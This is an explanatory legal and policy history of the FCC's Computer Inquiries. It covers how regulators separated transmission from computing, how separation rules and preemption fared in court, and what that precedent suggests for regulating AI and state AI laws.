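# The FCC Computer Inquiries as a Precedent for Regulating AI

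## How the FCC sorted communications from computing

The Computer Inquiries (Computer I, II and III) were three proceedings in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communication by wire and radio, decided how to treat computer services sold over telephone lines. The first opened in 1966, and the FCC issued its main order in the third in 1986, though it was still revising parts of it in 1998. The FCC kept carrying a customer's information from one place to another under the rules for telephone companies, and left most of what a computer did beyond that unregulated. Recent proposals for AI would similarly put duties on the infrastructure (chips, cloud computing, perhaps the large general-purpose models) and leave the applications alone. How much the precedent supports these proposals depends in part on whether the FCC could reliably tell the two sides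 apart, and its first test for doing so failed within a few years.

### The telephone monopoly and the 1956 decree

A common carrier is a business that must serve everyone who asks, on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. It must also file a tariff, a public document that lists each service's price and conditions. Congress first regulated telephone service in 1910 by amending a railroad statute, and the Communications Act of 1934 borrowed much of the same language (Samet, *Computers and Communications*, 1978). The usual justification for regulating telephone companies this way was natural monopoly. If a town had several rival companies, a household would have to subscribe to all of them to reach everyone, so it made sense to have one network and regulate its prices.

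For most Americans, the owner was the Bell System, which consisted of AT&T and its local telephone, long-distance and equipment companies. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit, *United States v. Western Electric*, by accepting a consent decree (a court order on agreed terms) that barred it from unregulated businesses. Once computers arrived, this meant that whenever the FCC declared an activity free of regulation, it also shut the country's largest communications company out of it. AT&T therefore had reason to argue that whatever it wanted to sell was communications, and its competitors had an equally good reason to argue that it was not. The decree had this effect until 1982, when a court modified it in the settlement that broke up the Bell System.

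### What the FCC asked in 1966

During the 1960s, businesses began to use shared computers over telephone lines. Dunn's *Policy Issues Presented by the Interdependence of Computer and Communications Services* gives airline reservations as a typical case, in which terminals at sales counters were linked to a central computer that tracked available seats. Dunn had worked on the study of these issues that the FCC commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute. The computer industry was anxious because, by the study's figures, computing costs were falling by about 25% a year while the cost of a telephone line had barely changed in a decade. Line costs stayed flat because even for a long-distance call, more than 80% of the cost was in the local plant. If these trends continued, the telephone bill would eventually be the largest expense of most such systems.

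A dispute over a stock quotation service helped put pressure on the FCC to separate communications from computing. The Bunker Ramo Corporation sold brokers a service called Telequote III over private lines leased from the telegraph carrier Western Union. Its next version, Telequote IV, also let brokers send messages to one another, which Bunker Ramo's computer stored and forwarded. Western Union refused to supply circuits for the new version, arguing that Bunker Ramo was now reselling communications, which only a carrier could do. Bunker Ramo withdrew the service before the FCC could rule, leaving open whether adding messaging had made the company a communications carrier.

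The FCC opened its inquiry in November 1966. History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry, quotes Bernard Strassburg, the official behind the inquiry, on the FCC's power to "reappraise and refashion any established policies" as technology advanced. According to the FCC's *Interdependence of Computer and Communication Services and Facilities* (1970), the agency asked whether carriers' services and rates suited people who were sending data, and which computer services that used communications lines the government should regulate, if any. It also asked on what conditions carriers could sell such services themselves, and whether the privacy of data held in computers and sent over the lines needed protection. Some 60 parties replied, in about 3,000 pages.

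### Computer I: judging a service by its main purpose

The FCC issued its final decision (28 FCC 2d 267) on March 18, 1971, by a vote of four to three, according to History of Computer Communications. Data processing was a competitive business, and the FCC saw "no need to assert regulatory authority" over it, even when customers reached the computer over telephone lines. The FCC believed it had the power to regulate data processing, and it reserved the right to reconsider if the industry's structure changed or abuses appeared. Carriers outside the Bell System could sell data processing through separate subsidiaries.

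Drawing the line between communications and data processing was harder. The rules defined data processing as using a computer to process information "as distinguished from circuit or message-switching", including storing, retrieving, sorting, merging and calculating. Message-switching was computer-controlled transmission in which "the content of the message remains unaltered". *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) describes this as an attempt to divide the world technologically into the computers that ran the network ("pure communications") and the computers at the ends of the lines, with which people interacted ("pure data processing").

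Many services combined communications and computing. The FCC called them hybrids and classified each by its primary function. If a service was mainly data processing and switched messages only incidentally, it was not regulated. If it mainly met the customer's communications needs, carrier rules applied, even if the seller had never been a carrier. The FCC would consider whether the offering was in substance a substitute for ordinary point-to-point service, and whether its message-switching could be separated from its data processing. It declined to give examples beyond that, saying that it lacked experience and did not want to hold back new services.

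In practice, this left much of the policing to the telephone companies. A carrier that suspected a customer of selling communications disguised as data processing could complain to the FCC or refuse to provide circuits, and the carrier might own a data processing affiliate that competed with that customer. Samet, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, pointed out that a firm starting a hybrid service could not know in advance whether it would be regulated. Even a favorable answer might not last, because the main thrust of a business can change.

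### The Dataspeed 40/4

In Computer I, the FCC assumed that data processing happened in a big central machine. By the mid-1970s, cheap memory and microprocessors had moved some of it into the terminal on the customer's desk and some into the telephone company's switches. AT&T forced the FCC to address this change in November 1975, when it filed a tariff for the Dataspeed 40/4 terminal. The terminal had enough memory for an operator to correct up to 72 lines of text on the screen before sending them to a distant computer. Seventy-nine vendors were selling at least 220 comparable terminals without having to file a tariff.

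AT&T called the terminal an improved teletypewriter. Operators had always been able to punch a message on paper tape and correct it before transmitting it, and AT&T argued that here too the customer controlled the content and the carrier changed nothing on the way. IBM replied that the terminal was doing work that the central computer used to do, and that moving data processing to another box did not make it communications. Both descriptions were accurate. The 1971 definitions did not specify whether transmission began when the operator pressed "send", in which case the content stayed unaltered, or at the first keystroke, in which case the machine helped to alter it.

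The FCC's staff and commissioners disagreed over AT&T's terminal. The chief of the Common Carrier Bureau rejected the tariff because the device existed to put data into computers and get it out again. In December 1976 the Commission overruled him. It reasoned that AT&T was not offering the central computer that made the terminal useful, and that sending text in blocks made better use of the line than sending one character at a time with pauses between. It limited the ruling to this one product. Samet criticized both decisions and suspected that the 1956 decree had influenced the second, since classifying the terminal as data processing would have kept AT&T out of the market. That suspicion is hard to prove, but it fits the incentives. It also points to a weakness in the test, because the classification mattered so much that the FCC could hardly choose one without considering who would benefit.

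Meanwhile, the FCC had opened Computer II, where it first tried to write a better definition of the same kind. It proposed to define data processing as any use of a computer that transformed the "semantic content, or meaning" of the input, or whose output was a programmed response to the input. Within months it had changed "semantic content" to "information content". Samet's example shows how hard both phrases were to apply. Suppose a customer orders ten widgets but already has five in stock, and a system changes the order to five. The system has clearly changed the information but arguably not the meaning. Automatic spelling correction would have counted as data processing under the proposal, even though it saves time on the line much as the Dataspeed did.

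### Computer II: basic and enhanced services

The FCC gave up on classifying the processing because it had become impossible to draw an "enduring line of demarcation" between communications and data processing, a phrase the federal appeals court quoted in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982). The FCC's final decision of April 7, 1980 (77 FCC 2d 384) instead separated basic transmission from everything else.

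Basic service, in that decision, is "a pure transmission capability" over a path that is "virtually transparent in terms of its interaction with customer supplied information". The definition of enhanced service is in section 64.702 of the FCC's rules, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) still carried nearly forty years later. It covers services offered over common-carrier transmission facilities used in interstate communications, and such a service is enhanced if it meets any one of these conditions:

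- it uses computer processing that acts on the "format, content, code, protocol or similar aspects" of what the subscriber transmits;
- it gives the subscriber "additional, different, or restructured information";
- it involves "subscriber interaction with stored information".

The same section exempts enhanced services from Title II of the Communications Act, the part that governs common carriers. The FCC also deregulated terminals. It classified them as "customer-premises equipment", which carriers could not include in a tariff, so it no longer had to decide whether a Dataspeed terminal counted as communications or computing.

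One of the staff members who drafted the passage explained the thinking in Marcus Spectrum's *Net Neutrality and the 1980 2nd Computer Inquiry Decision* (2010). Computer I had failed because technology changed, and the drafters expected any definition that depended on current machines to fail too, so they tried to write one that was neutral about technology. Their test depended on the service the customer was buying, and specifically on whether the customer's information came out as it went in. The computers in a digital network interleave many streams on one line, regenerate degraded signals and check for errors, and a packet-switched network, which cuts data into addressed blocks, processes data constantly. If using a computer had been enough to disqualify a service as basic, there would soon have been no basic services left.

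Read literally, though, the first condition would cover much of ordinary telephone service, because a network has to act on the format and code of a message to carry it. In a later ruling on Centrex, a switchboard service that telephone companies sold to businesses, the FCC conceded that the definition did not fully describe how a carrier might use computers in a basic service. It recognized a class of "adjunct" services, which run on computers but only make the telephone service easier to use, and it let carriers sell them under their ordinary tariffs. Features such as call forwarding and abbreviated dialing fit this class. They had worried the FCC in 1976 because either a terminal or a switch could provide them.

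Protocol conversion was the hardest service to classify. A protocol is the set of conventions on format, timing and error-checking that machines must share to exchange data, and conversion lets machines with different protocols communicate. It doesn't change the content of the message, so by the logic of transparency it looks like a basic service, but Computer II classed it as enhanced. The FCC's *Amendment of Sections 64.702 of the Commission's Rules and Regulations* (1986), a notice in the third inquiry, gives the reasons. No carrier had shown that it would lose much efficiency by keeping conversion separate, and allowing conversion into basic service might blur the new line between basic and enhanced services.

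The FCC began making exceptions almost at once. By 1986 it had relaxed its rules for two kinds of conversion that left the content of messages unchanged. Bell companies could include the first, between two packet-network standards, in their regulated basic service. The second, which connected simple terminals to packet networks, remained an enhanced service, but the companies could house the equipment for it in their own exchanges.

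In its 1986 notice, the FCC suggested a clearer test, under which a message is unchanged if the characters delivered match the characters sent. ABCD arriving as ABCD passes even if the computer code for the letters is different, but 1, 2, 3, 4 arriving as 10 does not, because the numbers have been added. By then, however, an industry of "value-added networks" was selling packet transmission with conversion built in, and under what the FCC called the "contamination theory" the enhanced part made the whole service enhanced. If the FCC reclassified conversion as a mere adjunct to transmission, these firms would become carriers for some of their services, exposed to state regulation and to the charges that carriers paid for access to local telephone networks. The FCC admitted that, on the functional analysis, the contamination theory was "not justified technically or logically", but it also said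 that the unregulated status of these firms had brought the public significant benefits. It kept the word "protocol" in the definition of enhanced services. The FCC thus seems to have decided the hardest case under Computer II more on a judgment about competition than on what conversion does to a message.

### Three services under both tests

An ordinary voice call is easy to classify under both inquiries. Under Computer I, it is circuit-switching, which the definition of data processing excludes. Under Computer II, it is a basic service, however many computers the exchanges use, because the listener hears what the speaker said.

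A voice mailbox is much harder to classify under Computer I. Computer I lists storing and retrieving as data processing operations, but a mailbox leaves the content of the message unaltered, as message-switching does. The mailbox is therefore a hybrid whose main purpose is open to argument. Callers leave messages to reach a person, which suggests communications, but a company that rents out mailboxes could say that it sells storage. The provider would have had to wait for a ruling. Computer II gives an immediate answer. The service is enhanced because the subscriber interacts with stored information. The FCC affirmed that classification in Computer III.

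Computer I and Computer II classified a packet network that converts protocols differently. Under Computer I, it was probably communications because it moved messages without altering them, so even a computer company would have had to become a carrier to run one. Under Computer II, a carrier's plain packet switching was still basic, but adding protocol conversion met the first condition for an enhanced service. Under the contamination doctrine, an independent operator's whole offering was then free of carrier regulation. A Bell company with the same equipment had to sell the transmission as a carrier and, until the waivers, keep the conversion in a separate subsidiary.

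### The three proceedings

According to the IT Law Wiki's *Second Computer Inquiry*, the FCC issued a tentative decision in Computer II in 1979, reconsidered its final decision twice, and won in the appeals court in 1982, after which the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Computer III kept the line between basic and enhanced services but changed the safeguards around it, and parts of it were still unresolved when the FCC issued its *Computer III Further Remand Proceedings* (1998). By then Congress had passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, whose two categories basically track the FCC's, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

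| Proceeding | Main dates | How the FCC sorted services | Condition for carriers entering the unregulated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer I (Docket 16979) | Notice 1966; tentative decision 1970; final decision 1971 | Communications or data processing, with hybrids judged by primary function | Separate subsidiary; the 1956 decree kept AT&T out |
| Computer II (Docket 20828) | Notice 1976; tentative decision 1979; final decision 1980 | Basic or enhanced | Separate subsidiary for AT&T and the Bell companies |
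| Computer III (Docket 85-229) | Order 1986; remand still open in 1998 | Basic or enhanced, as before | Rules on access, accounting and disclosure in place of separation |

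## How the boundary was policed, and what the rules achieved

Sorting services into basic and enhanced did not stop a telephone company from using one business to help the other. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Federal Communications Commission* (1990) describes two abuses the FCC feared. A carrier that also sold computing could charge some of its computing costs to its telephone customers, and could give rival computer companies worse connections than it gave itself.

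### The two abuses

Cost-shifting, or cross-subsidy, was possible because regulators based telephone rates on the carrier's reported costs. Suppose a hypothetical carrier has a million telephone customers and 10,000 computing customers. The two businesses make equal use of buildings and staff that cost $10 million a year, so each should bear $5 million. For computing, that is $500 per customer. Its other costs are also $500 per customer, so the carrier has to charge $1,000 a year to break even on computing. If it instead books $9 million of the shared cost to the telephone business, each telephone customer pays an extra $4 a year, which few will notice, and the carrier can sell computing for $600 without reporting a loss. An equally efficient rival with no telephone customers still has to charge $1,000.

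A carrier can discriminate against a rival even when its accounts are accurate. In a second invented case, the carrier and a rival both sell stock quotations over lines that cost $100 a month under the same tariff. The carrier's computer is inside the telephone exchange and answers in one second. The rival's computer is across town, behind older switches, and takes three. A regulator who checks only the prices will find nothing wrong, but a broker who makes 500 inquiries a day will wait about 17 minutes longer with the rival's service.

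A remedy for one of these abuses may do nothing about the other. A carrier that gave its rival an equally fast line could still move costs between accounts, and accurate accounting would not make the rival's line any faster. The FCC later lost in court partly because it did not clearly distinguish the two abuses.

### Separate companies

In Computer I, the FCC tried to deal with both abuses through "maximum separation". A carrier could sell data processing only through a separate corporation with its own books, officers, operating staff and computers. The carrier had to file every agreement it made with that corporation within 30 days, and it could not sell or promote the corporation's services. It also could not sell spare time on computers it used for communications. This last rule was expensive for carriers, because they bought computers large enough for the busiest hours and had a lot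 of spare capacity at other times. Carriers with annual revenues of $1 million or less were exempt, unless they belonged to a larger group.

Several telephone companies challenged the rules, and the Second Circuit upheld most of them in *GTE Service Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973). The court rejected the companies' argument that the FCC had shown only possible abuses and should wait for real ones. It held that the FCC was responsible for efficient telephone service at reasonable rates and could act before that service was harmed. But the court struck down two rules, one barring the subsidiary from using the carrier's name and another barring the carrier from buying data processing from its own subsidiary. The FCC had defended these mainly as protection for competition in data processing, a market it had just declined to regulate, and the court left that protection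 to the antitrust authorities. A regulator that declines to regulate a market may therefore find it hard to justify rules meant to protect competition there.

Maximum separation had a modest practical effect. The 1956 decree already kept AT&T out of data processing, and GTE, the largest of the companies that sued, had separated its data business in 1967. According to *The FCC and the “Pre-Internet”* (Blevins, 2016), a legal history based partly on filings in the FCC's archives, GTE accepted the FCC's tentative rules and sued only after the FCC had added to them.

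In Computer II, the FCC ultimately required separation only of AT&T. Other carriers that owned transmission facilities could offer transmission and enhanced services through one company if they "unbundled" transmission by selling it separately to every enhanced service provider on the same tariffed terms. Because terminals were now outside the tariffs, carriers also could no longer include their cost in regulated telephone rates. Blevins points out that for most carriers unbundling replaced a stricter duty, although later writers often remember it as a tough new one, and that data processing firms complained about the change at the time. The FCC singled out AT&T because of its national market power, but never explained why a company such as GTE, which had a monopoly over local lines in its own regions, was less of a danger there.

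The Bell breakup forced the FCC to reconsider whom the rule should cover. To settle the government's antitrust suit, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies on January 1, 1984, and they became seven regional groups. AT&T kept long-distance service and equipment manufacturing and could now enter data processing. The settlement barred the local companies from long-distance service and from "information services", a category much like enhanced services. The local companies argued that the breakup had also made the FCC's separation rule unnecessary. The FCC disagreed because each still controlled the only practical connection to most customers in its region. It also considered accounting rules a poor substitute for separation. If the employee who signed up a telephone customer also sold enhanced services during the same call, there was no reliable way to divide the cost of the call between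 the two services. Courts upheld the FCC's separation orders "in all respects", as *Illinois Bell Telephone Company v. Federal Communications Commission* recounts.

### Rules in place of separation

The FCC proposed to drop the requirement only 14 months after finishing that proceeding. Its Computer III order of June 1986 let the Bell companies combine basic and enhanced services once the FCC had approved their plans for nonstructural safeguards (rules on conduct instead of a separate company).

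The first access rule, comparably efficient interconnection, required a Bell company that offered an enhanced service to give competitors connections as good as the ones its own service used. In the stock quotation example, the rival's customers should no longer notice a delay. Open network architecture went further and required the company to design equal access into its whole network. Bell companies also had to tell competitors in advance about network changes that would affect them, and to share information on how customers used the network. To prevent cost-shifting, the FCC relied on accounting rules for dividing shared costs.

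The Ninth Circuit rejected this exchange in 1990. It accepted that separation had costs, though it called the evidence "marginal". It also accepted that discrimination had become harder, because the network's customers now included companies like IBM that could measure the quality of their connections, and some could bypass the local exchange by microwave or cable. But it found no support for the FCC's claim that cost-shifting had become less likely. The FCC had admitted that it could not conclude that the Bell companies' motive for cross-subsidy had weakened. It was also relying on accounting rules, which it had said a few years earlier would not catch the practice. When the FCC replied that the safeguards worked as a package, the court answered that open network architecture did nothing about cost-shifting.

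The FCC reopened the question in its *Computer III Remand Proceedings* in December 1990 and again decided to let the Bell companies integrate. When the Ninth Circuit reviewed that decision in 1994, it was satisfied that the FCC's strengthened accounting rules addressed cost-shifting, but it objected to the FCC's handling of discrimination. The FCC had originally presented open network architecture as a fundamental unbundling of the local network into parts that competitors could buy separately, but it then approved plans that did much less. It had not explained why the weaker version was enough to justify ending separation.

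In each decision, the court found a different gap in the FCC's reasoning. Neither decision held that integration was harmful or that separation was the better policy. Still, the rulings are useful evidence about how hard it is to replace separation. The FCC had to show that its substitutes dealt with both abuses at once, and it failed to do so in two attempts over eight years.

### Did the rules help the internet?

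Many writers credit the Inquiries with a large part in the internet's growth. Cannon concludes that the FCC's actions "certainly contributed to its success", and Blevins quotes a stronger phrase from the same article, "a necessary precondition". The argument is that online services depended on telephone lines, and the FCC kept those lines open to them without requiring the services to file tariffs or seek permission to start.

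*The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999), a working paper by an FCC lawyer, makes a similar case with more figures. It describes the effect of leaving data processing unregulated as "nothing short of explosive". By 1999, more than 6,000 internet service providers offered dial-up access in the United States, and over 95% of Americans could choose among at least four local providers. American providers took in more than $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe.

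These figures show that the American market was large and had many sellers, but not which policy made it so. Oxman attributes the gap with Europe mostly to how people paid for telephone service. Americans generally paid a flat monthly rate for local calls, while British users paid for calls by the minute even when their internet provider charged a flat fee. Leased lines were also much more expensive in Britain. State commissions, not the FCC, set American local rates, and the Inquiries didn't require those rates to be flat.

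The exemption from access charges is more closely connected to the Inquiries. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies by the minute to carry each call at both ends. In 1983, the FCC decided that enhanced service providers would not pay these charges and could buy ordinary business lines instead. At a hypothetical two cents a minute, a customer who spent 30 hours a month online would have cost the provider $36 in access charges, when a typical subscription was about $20. According to Oxman, the FCC granted the exemption partly because these providers were not subject to common-carrier regulation. That was a result of Computer II, so the Inquiries deserve some indirect credit for cheap dial-up. But the FCC made the exemption in a separate proceeding, and it could have left enhanced services unregulated while still requiring them to pay access charges.

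Blevins makes the most serious challenge to the usual story. In the 1960s, the data industry complained mainly about the tariffs of AT&T and other carriers. These barred customers from attaching their own modems, connecting private networks, sharing a leased line or reselling its capacity. Carriers billed a call that lasted seconds as three minutes. Someone who needed more than 2,000 bits per second had to pay for 50,000, because the carriers offered nothing in between. The FCC left these complaints out of its Inquiry decisions and took them up in other proceedings over about a decade.

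The best known of these is Carterfone. In 1959, Thomas Carter invented a device that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. AT&T barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied, and it threatened to penalize the device's users. The FCC ruled the restriction unlawful in 1968. AT&T then allowed outside equipment only through a protective device that customers had to rent from the telephone company, and several states also resisted. In 1973, state regulators published a study of 1,523 equipment problems and concluded that customers' own equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no "statistically meaningful differences" between that equipment and the telephone companies' own, according to History of Computer Communications. The FCC did not adopt general technical standards for attaching equipment until 1975.

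The FCC also let competitors build transmission networks. It approved MCI's private-line service between Chicago and St. Louis in 1969, six years after MCI applied, and opened the market to other specialized carriers in 1971. In 1976, it ordered carriers to let customers share and resell lines. AT&T often improved its own offers as soon as a competitor appeared. By 1979, a trade association reported that hundreds of companies were making modems, terminals and similar equipment. The FCC adopted Computer II a year later, so Blevins sees that decision largely as a result of the industry's growth. The FCC had also made little use of the Computer I rules, applying them in only two cases, both involving carriers.

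This evidence shows that a healthy data industry existed before 1980, and that unbundled transmission would have been of little use to a company that could not attach a modem or resell a line. It is weaker evidence that Computer I hardly mattered, because a promise not to regulate may encourage investment without producing any cases, and a count of cases would miss that. The proceedings were also hard to separate. MCI asked the FCC to take official notice of the complaints filed in Computer I, and the FCC relied on them when it admitted other carriers to the market. Blevins accepts this and argues that the Inquiries' most important contribution was information. Blevins also says that their effect after 1980 is difficult to isolate from that of the Bell breakup, which happened at nearly the same time and restricted the local companies more tightly than the FCC had.

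The available numbers on equipment and innovation mostly concern Carterfone and the breakup of AT&T. *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, an essay by Lawrence, the policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, reports that the number of telephone equipment firms nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972. That is consistent with an effect from Carterfone, but a before-and-after count can't rule out cheaper electronics as a cause. After the breakup, the share of local companies' purchases that came from AT&T's manufacturing arm fell, from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Patents in the industry also became more numerous and more varied. This evidence supports opening up a monopolized network, but it doesn't measure the effect of the line between basic and enhanced services or of the safeguards around it.

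In *The Federal Computer Commission*, Werbach (2005) disputes the idea that computers did well because the FCC stayed away from them. The FCC was setting rules for devices that plugged into the telephone network nearly a decade before the personal computer, and it later regulated the radio interference that computers give off. Werbach judges that most of these rules were good for the industry. His paper is a legal survey and doesn't estimate what would have happened without the rules, so it can't show how much the Inquiries contributed. But it does make it hard to cite the computer industry as an example of success without regulation, because the FCC regulated how data processing companies' machines connected to the network even while refusing to treat the companies as carriers.

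### What separation cost

A company that has to run two sets of staff, buildings and equipment will usually spend more than a company that runs one, and it may decide that some services aren't worth offering. The FCC called these costs "potentially very significant" in Computer III but did not try to measure them, and the Ninth Circuit found only one concrete example in the record. In that example, AT&T developed a voice message system called Custom Calling II in the early 1980s and asked for a waiver so that its local companies could sell it. The FCC refused, and later said that neither this system nor any substantial equivalent had reached the public.

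The economist Jerry Hausman tried to estimate what such delays cost consumers in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (1997). He estimated the demand for voice messaging and calculated that, by 1994, being able to buy it at the going price made consumers better off by more than $1 billion a year. If regulation delayed the service for years, consumers lost such a gain in each year of the delay, though the gain would have been smaller while the market was young.

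This estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of what separation cost, and it is large enough to take seriously. But it measures the value of voice messaging, not how much of the delay the FCC's rule caused. From 1984, the breakup settlement barred the local Bell companies from information services, whatever the FCC decided, and the antitrust court did not let them offer voice messaging until 1988. During those four years, lifting the FCC's separation rule would not have been enough to bring the service to market. The rule probably did matter before the breakup, although it allowed AT&T to sell voice messaging through its subsidiary. How much consumers lost in that earlier period depends on whether the service would have covered its costs without using the local exchanges, which cannot be determined from an estimate of demand. The estimate also leaves out what separation may have saved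 telephone customers and competitors by preventing abuse.

Randolph May, who was associate general counsel at the FCC when it developed Computer II, argues that the rules were right for their time but not for the later broadband market. In the Free State Foundation's *The Computer Inquiries* (2009), he writes that the safeguards worked "for a considerable amount of time" because the Bell companies had dominant market power. He also says that by the 1980s the FCC had come to see the costs of strict separation as greater than the benefits. By 2009, cable, telephone, wireless and satellite companies were competing to sell broadband, and May thought that separating transmission from information services would harm consumers far more than it helped them.

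May offers first-hand testimony about the FCC's concerns, but no measurements. The testimony is a fair account of what the FCC concluded in the 1980s, but the Ninth Circuit found no evidence that the costs of separation had risen since Computer II. May's broader argument is much stronger. It holds that the safeguards made sense because the telephone company had a monopoly and competitors could not reach customers without it. Even Blevins, who wants strict rules for broadband, largely agrees. They disagree about whether this was still true of broadband, because Blevins thinks cable companies have a near-monopoly on fast connections and May sees several rivals.

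## What law governed the unregulated side, from enhanced services to state AI laws

Antitrust, contract and consumer-protection law still applied to enhanced services after the FCC freed them from common-carrier rules, as it did to any other business. But a state utility commission could also regulate what the FCC would not, for example by requiring a tariff for voice mailboxes, and so defeat the FCC's policy in that state. The FCC responded with preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

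### States and enhanced services

Preemption was difficult because the Communications Act gives the FCC authority over interstate service and leaves intrastate service to the states. The telecommunications lawyer Geller called this a "puzzling conflict", because the same telephone lines and equipment carry both. A modem works the same way on a call across town as on one across the country, so a state that controls its use on local calls effectively controls its use on all calls.

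In Computer II, the FCC barred states from applying carrier regulation to terminals and enhanced services, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 1982. The ruling most firmly supports preemption for terminals. Spiwak's *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* cites it as support for the FCC's authority to preempt state rules to promote competition in customer equipment. The FCC already controlled that equipment through the telephone tariffs.

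The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the FCC's power in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The FCC had tried to override state rules on depreciation, which determine how quickly a telephone company writes off its equipment. The Court sided with the states, holding that an agency can preempt state law only when it acts within the authority Congress has given it. The decision left room for what lawyers now call the impossibility exception. The FCC may displace a state rule if the interstate and intrastate parts of a service cannot practically be separated and the state rule would interfere with a valid federal one.

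Computer III, issued a few weeks later, went well beyond that exception. The FCC wanted to let the Bell companies integrate their businesses, so it barred states from requiring separate subsidiaries, even for enhanced services sold within a single state. In 1990 the Ninth Circuit rejected this along with the rest of the order. As the FCC summarized the ruling, its preemption "lacked adequate justification". The FCC had shown that some state rules would defeat its goals, but the court required it to show this for every rule it displaced.

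On remand, the FCC preempted state separation rules only for services that mixed interstate and intrastate communications, and the Ninth Circuit accepted this limited preemption in 1994. A company could hardly run the intrastate half of a service through a separate subsidiary while integrating the interstate half. Nadler, in *Give Peace A Chance*, calls the whole conflict a "Twenty Years' War" in which the FCC won the early cases, up to 1982, and then overreached.

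### The 1996 Act and the reclassification of broadband

Congress wrote the FCC's distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information the user chooses "between or among points specified by the user" and "without change in the form or content". A company that sells telecommunications to the public offers a telecommunications service, and the Act treats it as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides that service. An information service gives customers the means to generate, store, transform, process, retrieve or otherwise handle information "via telecommunications".

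The Act also gave the FCC explicit power to preempt. Section 253 forbids state and local rules that prohibit any entity from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and directs the FCC to preempt them. The section does not mention information services. For those, the FCC could point mainly to a policy statement elsewhere in the Act favoring an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

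Broadband has moved between the two categories several times, though the definitions of those categories stayed the same. The FCC classified cable broadband as an information service in 2002, and the Supreme Court upheld that choice in *Brand X* (2005) as a permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. Later in 2005 the FCC put telephone companies' broadband in the same category and dropped the Computer II duty to sell the underlying transmission separately. In 2015 it reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service to support net neutrality rules, which stop broadband companies from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. It reversed that decision in December 2017 and restored it in 2024. The Sixth Circuit set aside the 2024 order in January 2025 and held that broadband is an information service. By then the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what statutes mean,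 so a future FCC cannot easily change the classification.

### A chatbot query under the definitions

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks whether the landlord can raise the rent. The tenant's broadband company carries the text to the AI company's servers. A model there processes the text and generates an answer, perhaps after searching the web, and the broadband company carries the answer back.

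Under the statute, the AI company's service would be telecommunications only if it transmitted information of the tenant's choosing, between points the tenant specified, without changing the content. The tenant chose which company to ask but did not name anyone to whom it should deliver the lease. The tenant also chose only the question, since the model composes the answer. The content changes because the tenant submits a lease and receives advice. The tenant buys transmission from the broadband company, not the AI company.

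The definition of an information service fits much better. The model processes the lease and generates the answer, the search retrieves pages, and the company may store the conversation. The result would have been the same under Computer II, because the tenant receives "different" information from what they sent.

The only real doubt concerns the words "via telecommunications". The advocacy group Public Knowledge, in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, argues that AI may no longer qualify even as an information service. It reasons that if broadband is not a telecommunications service, then nothing that reaches customers over broadband arrives via telecommunications. This seems to read too much into the Sixth Circuit's decision. The definition requires telecommunications, which is the act of transmitting, not a telecommunications service, which is the sale of that transmission. In *Brand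 X*, the Supreme Court accepted that cable companies used telecommunications to deliver broadband without offering the transmission as a separate service. In the same opinion that classified broadband as an information service, the Sixth Circuit wrote that "everyone agrees" that websites and online services offer information services.

The result is different when a telephone company uses AI to run its own network. The 1996 definition leaves out any capability used to manage a telecommunications system or service, much as the FCC had earlier left out "adjunct" features. Software that picks the best route for a call is therefore part of the telephone service, whether or not it uses AI. This exception affects what the FCC can do about state laws.

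### What the FCC has done about state AI laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted nearly 145, by a count that Spiwak cites. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to ask the FCC to evaluate whether such laws interfered with the agency's work under the Communications Act. On September 30, the FCC opened an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. In paragraph 53 of its notice, it asked whether state and local laws that govern or limit uses of AI were "prohibiting or effectively prohibiting the provision of wireline telecommunications services", which is the language of section 253.

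The attorneys general of the District of Columbia and 22 states, including California, Tennessee and Utah, opposed preemption of state AI laws in States of Arizona, California, Colorado, et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2025). They pointed out that the FCC had not defined AI, which could mean anything from a chatbot to the software that ranks products in an online shop. The laws at risk included rules on deepfakes, on software that landlords use to set rents, and on telling customers they are talking to a machine. The FCC had raised a similar question about wireless networks, and 19 states opposed preemption there too, in States of California, Colorado, Connecticut, et al.'s *Reply Comments* (2026).

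President Trump gave the FCC a second assignment on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The FCC's chairman would then have 90 days to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Chairman Brendan Carr told senators he would be "open-minded" about the task, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be ‘open-minded’ on Trump order* (2025). Commerce missed its March deadline and still had not published the list in late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), so the FCC's 90 days had not begun.

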